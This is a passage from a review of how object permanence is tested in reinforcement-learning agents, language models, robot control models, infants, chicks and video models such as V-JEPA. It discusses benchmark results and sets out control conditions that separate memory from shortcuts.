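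In the grid task, the agent looks down from the top of a large ramp as the goal falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It then has to go to the right hole and drop in. In the test, the holes are deep enough to hide the goal, but in the control they are too shallow. With more holes, the agent is less likely to find the goal by guessing.

The third is the chick-inspired task from the previous section, in which a goal rolls from the centre of the arena towards one side and ends up behind a wall. In some trials, a blackout starts while the goal is still equally far from both sides and ends once the goal is out of sight. The agent can then use the direction the goal was moving. Sometimes it can also reason by elimination, because there is only one wall or because one of the two walls is too low to hide the goal. In the control version, the goal stays visible at the end.

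Each of these tasks has a loophole, and Voudouris and colleagues paired the primate tasks with the chick task because the loopholes differ. The fraudster agents go to the place where they last saw the object, which solves the cups and the grid but not the blackout. Going behind the largest wall can solve many of the chick tasks, but it doesn't help with three cups of equal size or with holes in an open floor.

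| What the agent does | Three cups | Grid | Chick task with blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where it last saw the goal | Succeeds | Succeeds | Goes to the wrong place |
| Goes behind the largest wall | Has to guess, because the walls are equal | Gets no guidance, because there are no walls | Often succeeds |
| Tracks the hidden goal | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The pairing does not rule out an agent that has learned both rules and switches between them depending on whether the lights went out. To detect such an agent, an evaluator could separately report results from blackout trials with equally large walls on both sides. In those trials, wall size doesn't indicate where the goal is, so the agent needs to use how the goal moved before the lights went out.

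### Children, trained agents and an agent with no memory

Voudouris and colleagues tested 30 children aged 4 to 7, half of them five-year-olds, and several kinds of artificial agent. Ten of the agents had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Five of these used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), an algorithm that directly adjusts the agent's behaviour to earn more reward. The other five used Dreamer-v3, which also learns a model of how its surroundings will change and uses the model's predictions to choose actions. The training within each group of five ranged from basic tasks only (agent 1) to every basic and control task plus a sample of the hidden-goal tests (agent 5).

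Voudouris and colleagues compared the agents they tested with agents that acted at random and with a "heuristic" agent that followed a few hand-written rules. The heuristic agent approaches any goal it sees, avoids death zones and steers around walls. It has no memory, so it cannot track a hidden object. They required an agent to outperform both the random agents and the heuristic agent to count as showing robust object permanence.

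The children passed 74% of their tasks overall and the memoryless agent 43%. The best Dreamer-v3 agent passed 20%, and none of the PPO agents reached 10%, about the level of the random agents. These totals are not quite comparable, because the artificial agents played 4,202 tasks, fewer than half of them with a hidden goal, while the children played 38 hidden-goal tests after a short tutorial. On hidden-goal tasks alone, weighted by the children's mix of tasks, the scores are about 66% for the children, 27% for the memoryless agent and 15% for the best Dreamer-v3 agent.

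The separate scores are more informative than any total. The scores selected here are percentages of tasks passed, and "visible" refers to the control versions.

| Agent | Basic | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Memoryless agent | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
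| Dreamer 1 (basic tasks only) | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer 3 (all basic and control tasks) | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Dreamer 4 (basic tasks, some control and hidden-goal tasks) | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |
| Random agents | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The memoryless agent passed 49% of the chick tasks with a hidden goal, a surprisingly high score for an agent that forgets the goal the moment it disappears. Only some of these tasks included a blackout, so this is not a score for the blackout alone. The score is probably high because the chick arena lets an agent recover from mistakes. An agent that bumps into a wall and steers around it will sometimes find the goal behind it. In the cup task, an agent that takes the wrong ramp can no longer succeed, and the same memoryless agent passed only 11% of the time.

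The trained agents, Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4, passed 21% and 25% of the hidden chick tasks, well above the random agents' 3%. These scores are poor compared with that of an agent without any memory, but they might have been mistaken for early signs of object permanence if the random agents had been the only comparison. An evaluator can make the chick task stricter by scoring which side the agent turns to first, or by putting a death zone where a wrong turn leads. Animal-AI records the agent's position at every step, so the first turn is easy to recover.

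Most of the trained agents could also barely do the basic tasks, which require little more than approaching a goal, going up a ramp or avoiding a death zone. The random agents passed 34% of these tasks, while Dreamer 4 passed only 11%, even though it had trained on all of them. Agents with broader training tended to do worse on the basic tasks, perhaps because they lost early skills while learning later ones. When an agent that struggles with these tasks fails to find a hidden goal, we learn almost nothing about whether it knew where the goal was.

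The cup results are especially weak evidence for this reason. All ten trained agents passed less than 7% of the cup tasks when the goal was in plain view, so their near-zero scores with a hidden goal could come entirely from trouble with the ramps. The children also found the visible version hard, passing 47% of the time, which was slightly but not significantly worse than on the hidden version. But that 47% is a poor baseline because they played only one visible cup task, during the tutorial.

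The grid gives better evidence. Dreamer 3 found the goal in 70% of the tasks with shallow holes and 6% of those with deep ones, while the children scored about 70% on both. Dreamer 3 had practised on the shallow holes but never seen the deep ones, so some of this gap may come from familiarity. Dreamer 1 gives clearer evidence because it had trained on neither version. It passed 80% of the basic tasks, but its score dropped from 44% with shallow holes to 4% with deep ones. It did badly when it could no longer see the goal, either because it failed to remember the hole or because it had never learned to search for a hidden goal.

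Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence, but they limited this conclusion to the settings and training used for the algorithms in the study. That limit is important because none of the agents trained for more than 10 million steps, while the two best entries in the original Animal-AI competition, both modified versions of PPO, had trained for 20 and 70 million. The study is a good guide to running such a comparison, but its scores are for small agents from 2024 and don't show what reinforcement learning can achieve.

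### Language models in the same body

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave three general-purpose models that accept text and images (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) control of the Animal-AI body without any extra training for the task. At each turn, the model received a picture of the arena and its current reward and health, and replied with a short script of commands to move a number of units, turn a number of degrees, or write down its thoughts. All earlier pictures and scripts from the episode stayed in the prompt, so unlike the hand-coded agent, the models had a complete record of what they had seen.

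Each model attempted the same 40 tasks three times. The tasks came from the competition's test set, four from each of its ten levels, and ranged from fetching food in an open arena to using tools. The models completed some tasks in the two easiest levels but succeeded only sporadically at the other levels, including level 8, which covers object permanence and working memory. An earlier study had given the same tasks to 59 children aged 6 to 10, who did better than the models at every level. Adding a worked example to the prompt, with pictures and the commands that solved a simple task, made no consistent difference on the first three levels.

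The level 8 scores do not reliably measure object permanence in language models, because they rest on 12 attempts per model at four tasks, without a matched visible version of each. The interface also made the tasks harder. A model received only one picture, after its script had finished, so a model that turned half a circle could miss a goal off to its side. In a hiding test, it could miss the moment when the goal disappears. Models also often lined up almost correctly with a goal and then overshot it, and they had at most 30 scripts per episode. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the intended difficulty on some tasks, and suggest O-PIAAGETS for a more targeted test of object permanence.

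Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on these Animal-AI tasks in 2025 or 2026, so we can't tell how far scores have risen. A related test, *CheeseBench* (2026), gives partial evidence. It gave language models text versions of classic rodent experiments, including the radial maze, in which the subject has to remember over more than 20 steps which arms it has already visited. The contents of the arms are a hidden state that the subject changes as it goes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best overall of the six open-weight models (models anyone can download), passed 68% of all trials but only 10% in the radial maze, against about 70% for rodents. Models of that size are far behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the 10% is not a fair estimate for language models in general.

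Since 2024, models have improved most clearly at following objects on video. GPT-6.1 got a perfect score on the card version of the shell game, so a current model would probably be much better than GPT-4o at keeping track of a goal in Animal-AI, at least while it can watch the goal move. That score doesn't show whether the model could also steer the body to the right hole. "Memory tests for robot control models" describes shell games in which a robot has to act on what it remembers. Researchers have also begun to test models that generate video instead of controlling a body. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), for instance, includes scenes in which a container carries a hidden object to a new place.

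An evaluator running O-PIAAGETS on a current model should start with the basic tasks and the visible versions, and move on to hidden goals only once the model passes these reliably. The memoryless agent should play the same tasks. During the frozen period at the start, the model should receive a continuous series of pictures rather than one at the end. Otherwise a model that was never shown the goal falling into a hole would get the same score as one that saw it fall and lost track of it.

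## Memory tests for robot control models

Many models that control robot arms would fail the cups task no matter how well they saw and moved, because by the time they reach for a cup, nothing in their input shows where the ball went. A vision-language-action model usually receives only the instruction, the current camera images and the position of its own arm, and sometimes a few earlier frames. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) lists how many frames four such models receive: one for OpenVLA, two for Octo, six for RT-1 and 16 for RoboVLMs. At ten frames a second, 16 frames cover only 1.6 seconds.

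Suppose the ball goes under A in one trial and under B in the next. Once the window no longer includes the hiding, the model's input is the same in both trials, so it will choose A with the same probability in both, however much it is trained. *μVLA* (2026) adds that standard training picks single moments from demonstrations in random order, so the model never has to carry information from one moment to the next.

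*Divide-and-Remember* (2026) states the general condition that a task needs memory when the shortest history it requires is longer than the history the model receives. Before running any model, a tester can look for two histories that end in nearly the same view but require different actions, a check that Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*. If no such pair exists, the task does not test memory, even if it takes a long time or some objects are out of sight.

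### Ways to add memory

The most direct remedy is a longer window. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives the model its whole video history with timestamps and reports the best results so far on four memory benchmarks. However, a long history takes time to process. *MemoryWAM* (2026) tests models on a shell game in which a person swaps real cups in front of a robot. A model that kept every past frame found the hidden cube in 13 of 20 trials, and it failed because it was too slow to catch some of the swaps. The MemoryWAM model, which keeps the first two and latest four frames in full and compresses the rest fifteenfold, found the cube in 18 of 20. Twenty trials are too few to be sure which model is better, but a tester should still check how often a robot observes the scene before attributing failures to its memory.

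Other models have a recurrent state, a fixed amount of memory that the model rewrites at every step. In *μVLA*, the state consists of 64 tokens, the units in which the model processes its input. Like the belief update, a recurrent state replaces a growing history with a summary, but that summary need not be a probability distribution. The model also has to keep or discard information before it is clear what later steps will require.

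A third group of models stores past experiences and looks them up. Shi and colleagues' model, SEEK, retrieves the stored entry that most resembles the current view. It also keeps its latest interactions and a counter of completed stages. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that stores the past as written notes. A tester can read the notes to see whether the robot recorded the wrong cup or recorded the right one and reached for another.

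### Show a cue, hide it, require an action

MIKASA-Robo-VLA is a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, published in October 2026. Most of its tasks follow the same pattern as RememberColor5, in which the robot sees a coloured cube, the table goes empty, and then five cubes of different colours appear. The robot has to touch the one that matches the first.

The information gap is the time between the last moment a needed cue is visible and the moment the agent must act on it. Cherepanov and colleagues take both moments from the task's schedule, so the gap doesn't depend on which model is tested. In the shuffled shell game, the robot sees which of three cups covers a ball, and the cups then change places for a random 20 to 35 steps. The robot receives one frame per step at ten frames per second, so the median gap of 28 steps is 28 frames, or 2.8 seconds. By the time the robot can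 act, a 16-frame window no longer includes the ball or about the first 12 frames of the shuffle. In a longer version, the median gap is 250 frames, or 25 seconds.

The gap is different from the length of the task. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, keeps everything relevant in view, and *μVLA* quotes a 94.5% success rate for a memoryless model on LIBERO's long tasks. Fifteen of the MIKASA-Robo-VLA tasks have a gap of zero but still require memory. In one, the robot watches a cube trace a series of shapes and then has to trace the same series with another cube. It can start as soon as the demonstration ends, so the gap is zero, but a typical run takes about 70 seconds and the robot has to remember the later shapes while it traces the earlier ones.

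The timetable sets the gap for 70 of the 90 tasks, and in 28 of these it is longer than 16 frames. Six of the 28 are timing tasks, in which the robot has to wait a set number of steps after a lamp turns green before moving a cube. Cherepanov and colleagues note that these test whether the robot tracks elapsed time, not whether it recalls a hidden cue. In another 10 tasks, the gap depends on how fast the robot works.

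The last 10 tasks are controls in which the cue never disappears. In six, the robot intercepts or catches a ball that rolls in full view, and in the other four it turns a peg by an angle stated in the instruction. These tasks test whether a robot can make difficult movements, but none of them is a memory task with the cue kept visible. A tester should add such versions, for example by leaving the sample cube on the table or making the cups transparent.

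*Remember what you did?* (2026) shows the value of a closely matched control in tests where a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. When the current view showed everything the robot needed, a model with memory succeeded in 98% of trials and a similar model without memory in 94%. When the robot had to push the block to three goals without repeating any, and the view did not show which ones it had already reached, the success rates were 94% and 56%. The physics of pushing was the same in both tasks, so the wider gap in the second most likely arose because the robot's progress was hidden.

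### What the memoryless baseline shows

Cherepanov and colleagues trained π0.5 on demonstrations of 14 of the 90 tasks. It received the current images and the arm's position but no earlier frames. Over 20 episodes per task, its mean success rate was 0.211, with a standard error of 0.044.

Whether 0.211 is a good score depends on what it is compared with. Random movements succeeded only once in 4,500 episodes, but a robot that reaches accurately and has forgotten the cue would still pick the right one of five cubes 20% of the time. Seven of the 14 tasks involve a simple choice like this. π0.5 succeeded in 33 of the 140 episodes of these tasks, and guessing would succeed in about 35 on average, so its successes on them are no evidence that it used the cue.

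Cherepanov and colleagues attach several caveats to the baseline and do not treat its overall success rate of 0.211 as a ceiling for models without memory. The result comes from one training run, and the 14 tasks are not a representative sample. Two of them are controls that need no memory. The model carries out eight actions before it looks again, and it learned only from successful demonstrations, which show little about recovering from mistakes. It succeeded in 1 of 60 episodes on the three longest tasks and in 58 of 220 on the others, but the longest tasks also require the robot to reproduce sets, orders or movements, so their length may not explain the difference.

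A model without memory can do very well in one supplementary test, the static shell game, where the cups stay where they are and the robot pushes the one that hides the ball. A version of π0.5 without memory succeeded 93% of the time when it carried out eight actions after each look. When it chose a new action at every step, it succeeded 28% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. This game has no delay after the ball is hidden, so the model could probably plan its push while the ball was still visible and finish it without looking again. A robot could also lean its arm towards the right cup before the ball disappears, and the arm's position would then show which cup to push. To prevent both, the tester can hold the arm in a neutral position until the ball has been out of sight for longer than one sequence of actions.

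The benchmark also has a leak of the kind discussed in "Stating the claim and the explanations it must beat". On six memory tasks, including three shell games, the simulator's output has an extra channel that contains the answer at every step. π0.5 never received this channel, but testers have to remove it before passing the rest of the output to a model. Cherepanov and colleagues advise discarding any results from models that received it, because testers can't tell from a score whether a model used it.

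### Retention and updating in the shell game

The static shell game requires only retention, while the shuffled one also requires updating. Comparing the two does not isolate updating, because the gap also differs, from zero in the static game to a median of 28 frames in the shuffled one. A robot that wins only the static game may be unable to update, or its memory may fade within three seconds.

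Testers could tell these apart with a version in which the cups stand still for the same 20 to 35 steps. The benchmark's 90 tasks don't include this version, but testers can change the settings.

| Version | Wait before acting | Do the cups move? | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | None | No | Retention while it reaches |
| Static with a wait | 2 to 3.5 seconds | No | Retention through the wait |
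| Shuffled | 2 to 3.5 seconds | Yes | Retention and updating |
| Shuffled, transparent cups | 2 to 3.5 seconds | Yes | Neither |

If the robot's errors in the shuffled game fall mostly on the ball's original position, it has remembered that position without updating it. If they are spread evenly over the wrong cups, it has probably lost track of the ball altogether. Even a perfect score would not show that the robot can handle the blackout swap described in the first section, because the cups in this game move in plain view.

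### HIDE and two kinds of failure

HIDE, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues published in September 2026, has 15 simulated tasks. Five involve counting, such as pressing a button a given number of times. Another five require the robot to remember how something was earlier, and the last five to keep track of its own progress, for example while searching drawers. Each model learned from 100 demonstrations of each task and then attempted 25 new episodes per task.

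π0.5 succeeded in 14.4% of episodes. SAM2Act+, a model with a store of past images, succeeded in 51.2%, and SEEK in 62.9%. However, SAM2Act, which lacks the added memory, already scored 42.7%. That is more than twice the 18.1% that Shi and colleagues report for the recurrent model from *μVLA*. A model's total score on HIDE therefore depends heavily on how well it handles objects, and the fairest estimate of what memory adds comes from comparing a model with its own memoryless version. For SAM2Act the gain is 8.5 percentage points, and for the recurrent model it is 4.2.

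Individual tasks also need checking. In one recall task, the robot weighs a pepper and then puts it in a different container from the one it came from. GR00T-N1.7, a model without added memory, succeeded in 96% of episodes, while SEEK succeeded in 24%. The task has only two variants, so a model guessing the container would be right about half the time. GR00T probably used some clue in the current view or in its own movements, and SEEK's low score must have some cause besides a lack of memory.

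When Shi and colleagues added SEEK's three forms of memory one at a time, the stage counter helped most with counting, the window of recent interactions with progress, and the retrieved entry with recall. A robot that can count its own actions may still be unable to remember where an object was.

On four real-robot tasks, SEEK averaged 89%, SAM2Act+ 47% and π0.5 13%.

### A shell game with a real robot

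Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory VAM*, tested a robot that watches someone place a toy under a cup. The cups may then change places, and the robot has to lift the one with the toy. The robot's model, MemoryVAM, combines the latest four frames with a compressed record of the whole episode. It succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 5% for the same model without the record.

The full model's 75% success rate is good evidence that a real robot can use its history to find a hidden object. Its 70-point lead over the memoryless model doesn't measure how much remembering the toy helped, because the memoryless model evidently had trouble acting at all. That model scored 0% when it only had to pick up a toy once, a task on which the full model scored 95%. Its 5% on the cup task is also lower than a robot should score by lifting a cup at random, unless there were at least 20 cups. A better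 comparison would be a memoryless robot that reliably lifts the right cup when the cups are transparent. Separate scores for trials with and without a swap would also show whether the robot updated the toy's position or only remembered its original position.

### Success after training on the same task

Nearly all of these models learned from demonstrations of the tasks they later attempted. A robot still can't succeed by memorising one movement, because the ball's position varies from trial to trial, so a score well above chance shows that it remembered the cue during the delay. But it may have learned to do this only for one kind of cue, one range of delays and one response. The demonstrators in MIKASA-Robo-VLA also had access to the simulator's hidden facts, so they never needed to look under a cup to find the ball. Copying them does little to teach a robot to check when it is unsure.

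*μVLA* tested how far such training transfers. On five training tasks, the recurrent model averaged 0.84, compared with 0.48 for a memoryless model trained on the same ordered data. On 11 new tasks with familiar memory demands, the recurrent model averaged 0.23 and the memoryless model 0.07. On seven tasks with new memory demands, they averaged 0.16 and 0.07, respectively.

These averages understate how well the memory worked. One comparison model had the first frame of the episode, which usually shows the cue, in its input at every step. It still averaged only 0.24 on the 11 new tasks, so most failures there had a cause other than forgetting. For example, the recurrent model pushed the right cup in 95% of static shell games, but both it and the model with the first frame scored zero when they had to touch the cup instead, because they had trouble with the unfamiliar movement. Also, four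 of the seven tasks with supposedly new memory demands are the peg-turning tasks, which Cherepanov and colleagues class as controls that need no memory. On the other three, which require the robot to remember a shape after practising with colours, the recurrent model averaged 0.37 and the memoryless one 0.10.

Longer delays hurt the model's performance more than unfamiliar colours did. The model was trained on RememberColor5 with phases of one to five steps, and it scored 0.93 when each phase lasted three steps. At 20 steps, or two seconds, its score fell by about three quarters, to near chance. When all five colours were new, it scored 0.48.

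To test transfer to new hiding events, a tester should freeze the model after training and change one thing at a time. If the robot has practised with shuffled cups, the tester can lengthen the shuffle, then return to the old timing and move the ball behind a sliding screen or carry it across the table in a closed box. The final movement should stay the same, so that the robot doesn't fail because the movement is unfamiliar. Each new event also needs a version with the object in view. Showing the robot the first frame again is a valid control only if the object stays put, since after a shuffle that frame shows the wrong place. With three possible locations, a robot that guesses has less than a 1% chance of being right in 22 or more of 40 trials, so 22 is a reasonable minimum for each new event.

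## Tests that measure surprise at impossible events

Some robots in the memory tests probably remembered the cue and then failed at the movement. A violation-of-expectation test avoids this problem because the subject only has to watch. The tester shows the subject two closely matched events, one possible and one impossible, and measures which surprises it more. Psychologists developed the method for infants too young to search for hidden objects, and researchers now use it on video models, many of which have no body.

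### The drawbridge experiment

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman sat 21 infants in front of a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to its floor. The screen rose away from the infant, turned 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, and then returned. The infants watched this until they habituated, or lost interest. An infant had habituated when its looking time over three trials in a row was half or less of its looking time over the first three.

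The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen, in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen turned the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone, and then came back to reveal the box in its original place. The experimenters created this illusion by using a one-way mirror to switch between two otherwise identical stages, only one of which contained the box.

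The infants had already seen the 180-degree movement many times. If they forgot the box as soon as the screen hid it, the 120-degree movement should have interested them more, because it was new. Instead they looked longer at the impossible 180-degree movement, in all three pairs of test trials and regardless of which event came first. If infants had no preference, a difference this large would turn up in about four experiments out of 10,000.

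To check whether infants simply prefer the larger movement, the experimenters showed 22 other infants the same two movements with the box beside the screen, where it blocked neither. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree movement first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials.

Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden box to stay where it is and expect a solid screen to stop against it. An infant needs both expectations to find the event surprising, so a null result would not have shown which one was missing. They also suggested that infants this young don't search for hidden toys because, before about nine months, they can rarely combine two actions, such as removing a cover and then grasping what is under it. Baillargeon (1987) tried a similar method on younger infants in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4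 1/2-Month-Old Infants*. The four-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer at the impossible event, but among the three-and-a-half-month-olds, only those who had habituated quickly did.

### Familiar events and new ones

The inference from the drawbridge depends on the idea that habituated infants prefer what is new. But infants sometimes prefer a familiar event, especially if they have not finished taking it in. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, point out that the impossible event contained the familiar 180-degree movement, so a preference for familiar movements would produce the same result as surprise. Their model of looking time makes the problem easy to see:

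looking time = L ± R ± B ± P

L is the infant's general level of looking. The model adds R if the screen's rotation differs from the one in habituation and subtracts R if it is the same. It adds or subtracts B in the same way, depending on whether the presence of the box (the "block") differs from habituation. It adds P if the event is impossible and subtracts P if it is possible. A negative R or B means that the infant prefers what is familiar.

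After habituation to the 180-degree movement alone, looking time is L − R + B + P for the impossible event and L + R + B − P for the possible event. The difference is 2P − 2R, so infants will look longer at the impossible event if it surprises them (positive P) or if they prefer the familiar rotation (negative R).

To separate these explanations, Bogartz and colleagues habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events: the screen turning 180 degrees with no block, the screen stopping at a block, or the screen passing through a block. Every infant then saw all three events, plus a screen that stopped at 120 degrees with no block. Including P in the model barely changed its fit to the looking times (p = 0.92). The 12 infants who repeated the original conditions looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds on average and at the impossible one for 13.9. This was the opposite of the 1985 result,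 but the difference was not significant. Infants also took no longer to habituate to the impossible event than to the others. In another experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the first event three times were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation than those who had seen it seven times, as the familiarity account predicts.

These results weaken the drawbridge evidence but aren't conclusive. The failed replication tested only twelve infants, who saw each test event once. The 1985 control group's results are also hard to explain by familiarity, because those infants had habituated to the same rotation by the same criterion. With the box beside the screen, neither event was impossible, so P cancels out and a preference for the familiar rotation should have appeared on its own. It appeared only in the first pair of trials, and only when the familiar rotation came first.

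*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies and found that infants respond both to how new an event looks and, separately, to whether it breaks an expectation. The university announcement, OneNeuro Initiative's *Babies' long looks* (2024), presents this as validation of the method. That is reasonable for the method as a whole, but a single experiment can still fail to separate the two effects.

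Researchers also disagree about what a long look means. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, it may reflect only the detection of a surprising outcome, or also a motive to explore and explain it. *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large study of when infants switch from preferring familiar events to preferring new ones, describes the causes of infants' visual preferences as poorly understood.

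A tester can avoid much of this dispute by comparing events that end identically. In *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, infants first saw either an object or an empty place behind a cover. The cover later opened to reveal either an object or an empty place. An empty place was surprising only if there had been an object before, but it looked the same in both cases. The widening of the infants' pupils gave evidence of tracking at 18 months but not at 10, much later than the drawbridge experiment suggests. Either looking times led psychologists to overestimate young infants, or pupils are a less sensitive measure.

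### Chicks raised among hidden violations

Experience could in principle teach an animal that hidden objects do not stay where they were hidden. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* tested this with eight chicks, which spent their first four days with a virtual object that repeatedly moved behind one of two screens. For four of the chicks, the object always came out from behind the same screen, while for the other four it always came out from behind the opposite screen, which it could not have reached along any continuous path. The two patterns were equally regular, so a chick that learned only from experience could have learned either.

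The chicks in the unnatural world saw thousands of these violations and no normal events. In the tests, the object went behind a screen and stayed hidden. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the screen it had gone behind, including the four that had only seen it come out from behind the other screen.

This experiment measured searching rather than surprise, and a chick that goes to where it last saw the object would do the same. It therefore shows that contrary evidence did not change where the chicks searched, but it is weaker evidence of what they expected. Chicks raised with objects that visibly jump about, however, do worse on later object-permanence tests. The chick researchers suggest that patterned activity in the retina before hatching prepares the brain to expect objects to persist, and that an early critical period then fixes this expectation. A video model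 has no such preparation or critical period unless its designers build them in, so its expectations may depend much more on its training videos.

### Surprise as prediction error

Looking time has no equivalent in a video model, so researchers measure surprise by how wrong the model's predictions are. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, did this with V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA does not predict pixels. An encoder turns the video into a learned description, which is a long list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the numbers for the missing part. In a surprise test, the missing part is the future:

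S(t) = ‖ p(f(past)) − g(future) ‖₁

- The past is a run of C frames starting at time t, and the future is the M frames that follow.
- f is the encoder, and p(f(past)) is the predictor's estimate of the future frames' description.
- g(future) is the description the model produces once it has the real future frames.
- ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

The surprise for a whole video is usually the average of S(t) over successive windows. The model then gets a score over many matched pairs of videos:

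accuracy = pairs in which the impossible video has the higher surprise ÷ all pairs

Guessing gives 50%. Surprise here means V-JEPA's prediction error, not the negative logarithm of a probability as in the first section, because V-JEPA outputs no probability. The error also rises at anything hard to predict, such as a new object entering the scene. A single value therefore means little, and the two videos in a pair have to match in everything except the impossible event.

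### IntPhys and IntPhys 2

IntPhys is a 2019 benchmark of simple simulated scenes in which an object may vanish, change shape or jump to another place, sometimes behind a screen. V-JEPA reached 98% on its matched pairs, while untrained networks with the same design scored close to 50%. On the benchmark's private test set, V-JEPA did at least as well as online volunteers on every property. Both V-JEPA and the volunteers did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

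V-JEPA scored lower on other benchmarks, with 66% on GRASP's simulated videos and 62% on InfLevel-lab's films of real objects. On object permanence, trained networks clearly beat untrained ones in all three benchmarks. They were not measurably better on solidity or collisions, perhaps because objects rarely interact in the training videos or because the model received too few frames per second.

For each property, Garrido and colleagues used the number of past frames that gave the best score, so 98% is close to the most the model can achieve. When they fixed one setting for everything, they used two past frames and 14 predicted ones. They suggest that the model may be better at predicting far ahead than at remembering an object that has gone out of view. If so, a model could score well on IntPhys with very little memory for hidden objects.

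*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark of 1,416 photorealistic videos. In every video something goes out of view, sometimes because the camera moves. The videos come in sets of four. In two videos from one set, a ball rolls towards a brick and either changes course or passes straight through it. The other two videos have no brick, so rolling straight on is possible and changing course is not. Each path is therefore possible once and impossible once, so finding one path harder to predict than the other does not improve a model's score.

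| Percent correct | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The scoring favoured the models in one respect, because their main-set figures are the best of several runs, while the human figure is a majority vote among three people per video. The people had the advantage of first watching ten videos of possible events to get used to the simulator. Neither difference could account for a gap of about 40 points.

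The table dates from August 2025, so it gives little information about the strongest models of late 2026. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports more recent V-JEPA 2 scores on IntPhys 2, between 52.8% and 54.0% depending on the number of past frames.

### What V-JEPA 2 predicts while an object is hidden

Xie and Alanwar examined V-JEPA 2's prediction for the hidden region itself, because a surprise score for a finished video does not show what the model predicted about the object while it was out of view.

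One test uses simple scenes in which a ball moves steadily along a row. Each scene has two versions, one in which the ball keeps moving after the middle of the clip and one in which it vanishes there. The versions are identical, pixel for pixel, except in the strip along which the ball travels. From the middle of the clip onwards, the encoder does not receive this strip, and the predictor fills it in from everything else. The test then compares the filled-in strip with the encoder's description of each version and records which is nearer. Since the visible parts are the same in both versions, the predictor can infer that there was a ball only from information before it disappeared.

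The result, which they call a belief reading, is the share of 60 scenes in which the model's prediction was closer to the version with the ball. It is not a belief state as defined in the first section, because the model does not give a probability.

V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes. For the middle one, ViT-H, the reading fell from 0.92 in the first step after the ball disappeared to 0.00 in the next, which began 0.27 seconds later. It fell from 0.58 to 0.00 for the small model and from 0.98 to 0.17 for the large one, so a bigger model did not solve the problem.

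To find out how much of this came from memory, Xie and Alanwar ran the same scenes with no ball at any point. ViT-H's reading should have been zero, but it was 0.30 in the first step. In 18 of the 60 scenes, the prediction was nearer to a version containing a ball the model had never seen. The 0.92 therefore overstates how much the model remembered, even in the first step. In the next step, the reading was 0.00 with or without the ball.

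ViT-H did better when the ball stopped moving before it disappeared. From about half a second on, its prediction was nearer to the version with the ball in 41% of scenes on average. But copying the last view of the ball would have given 97 to 98%.

While the ball was visible, a probe trained on the encoder's output detected it every time, even when its radius was only four pixels. After a box closed over the ball and moved on, a probe could still tell from the part of the encoder's output that described the box whether there was a ball inside, with 91 to 100% accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. The hiding and the later frames were in the same clip, so this does not show that the encoder can carry a memory from one clip to another. In the predictor's output for the same kind of scene, the encoder's probe found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

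The predictor does retain some trace of the ball. On a scale where 0 matches the version without the ball and 1 matches the version with it, ViT-H's prediction for the moving ball was at 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball. The trace lasted over three seconds, but it was usually too weak to bring the prediction closer to the version with the ball than to the version without it.

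The result also depends on how much of the scene is visible. V-JEPA 2 was trained on videos with about 90% of the picture missing, while the main test hid only one strip. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surroundings, ViT-H kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, although the other two model sizes still lost it almost at once. A likely reason is that the predictor fills in a gap from whatever surrounds it at the same moment and draws on the past only when there is little else to use. In another test, making the ball visible again in the last four frames changed the prediction only in the step right next to those frames, which fits this explanation.

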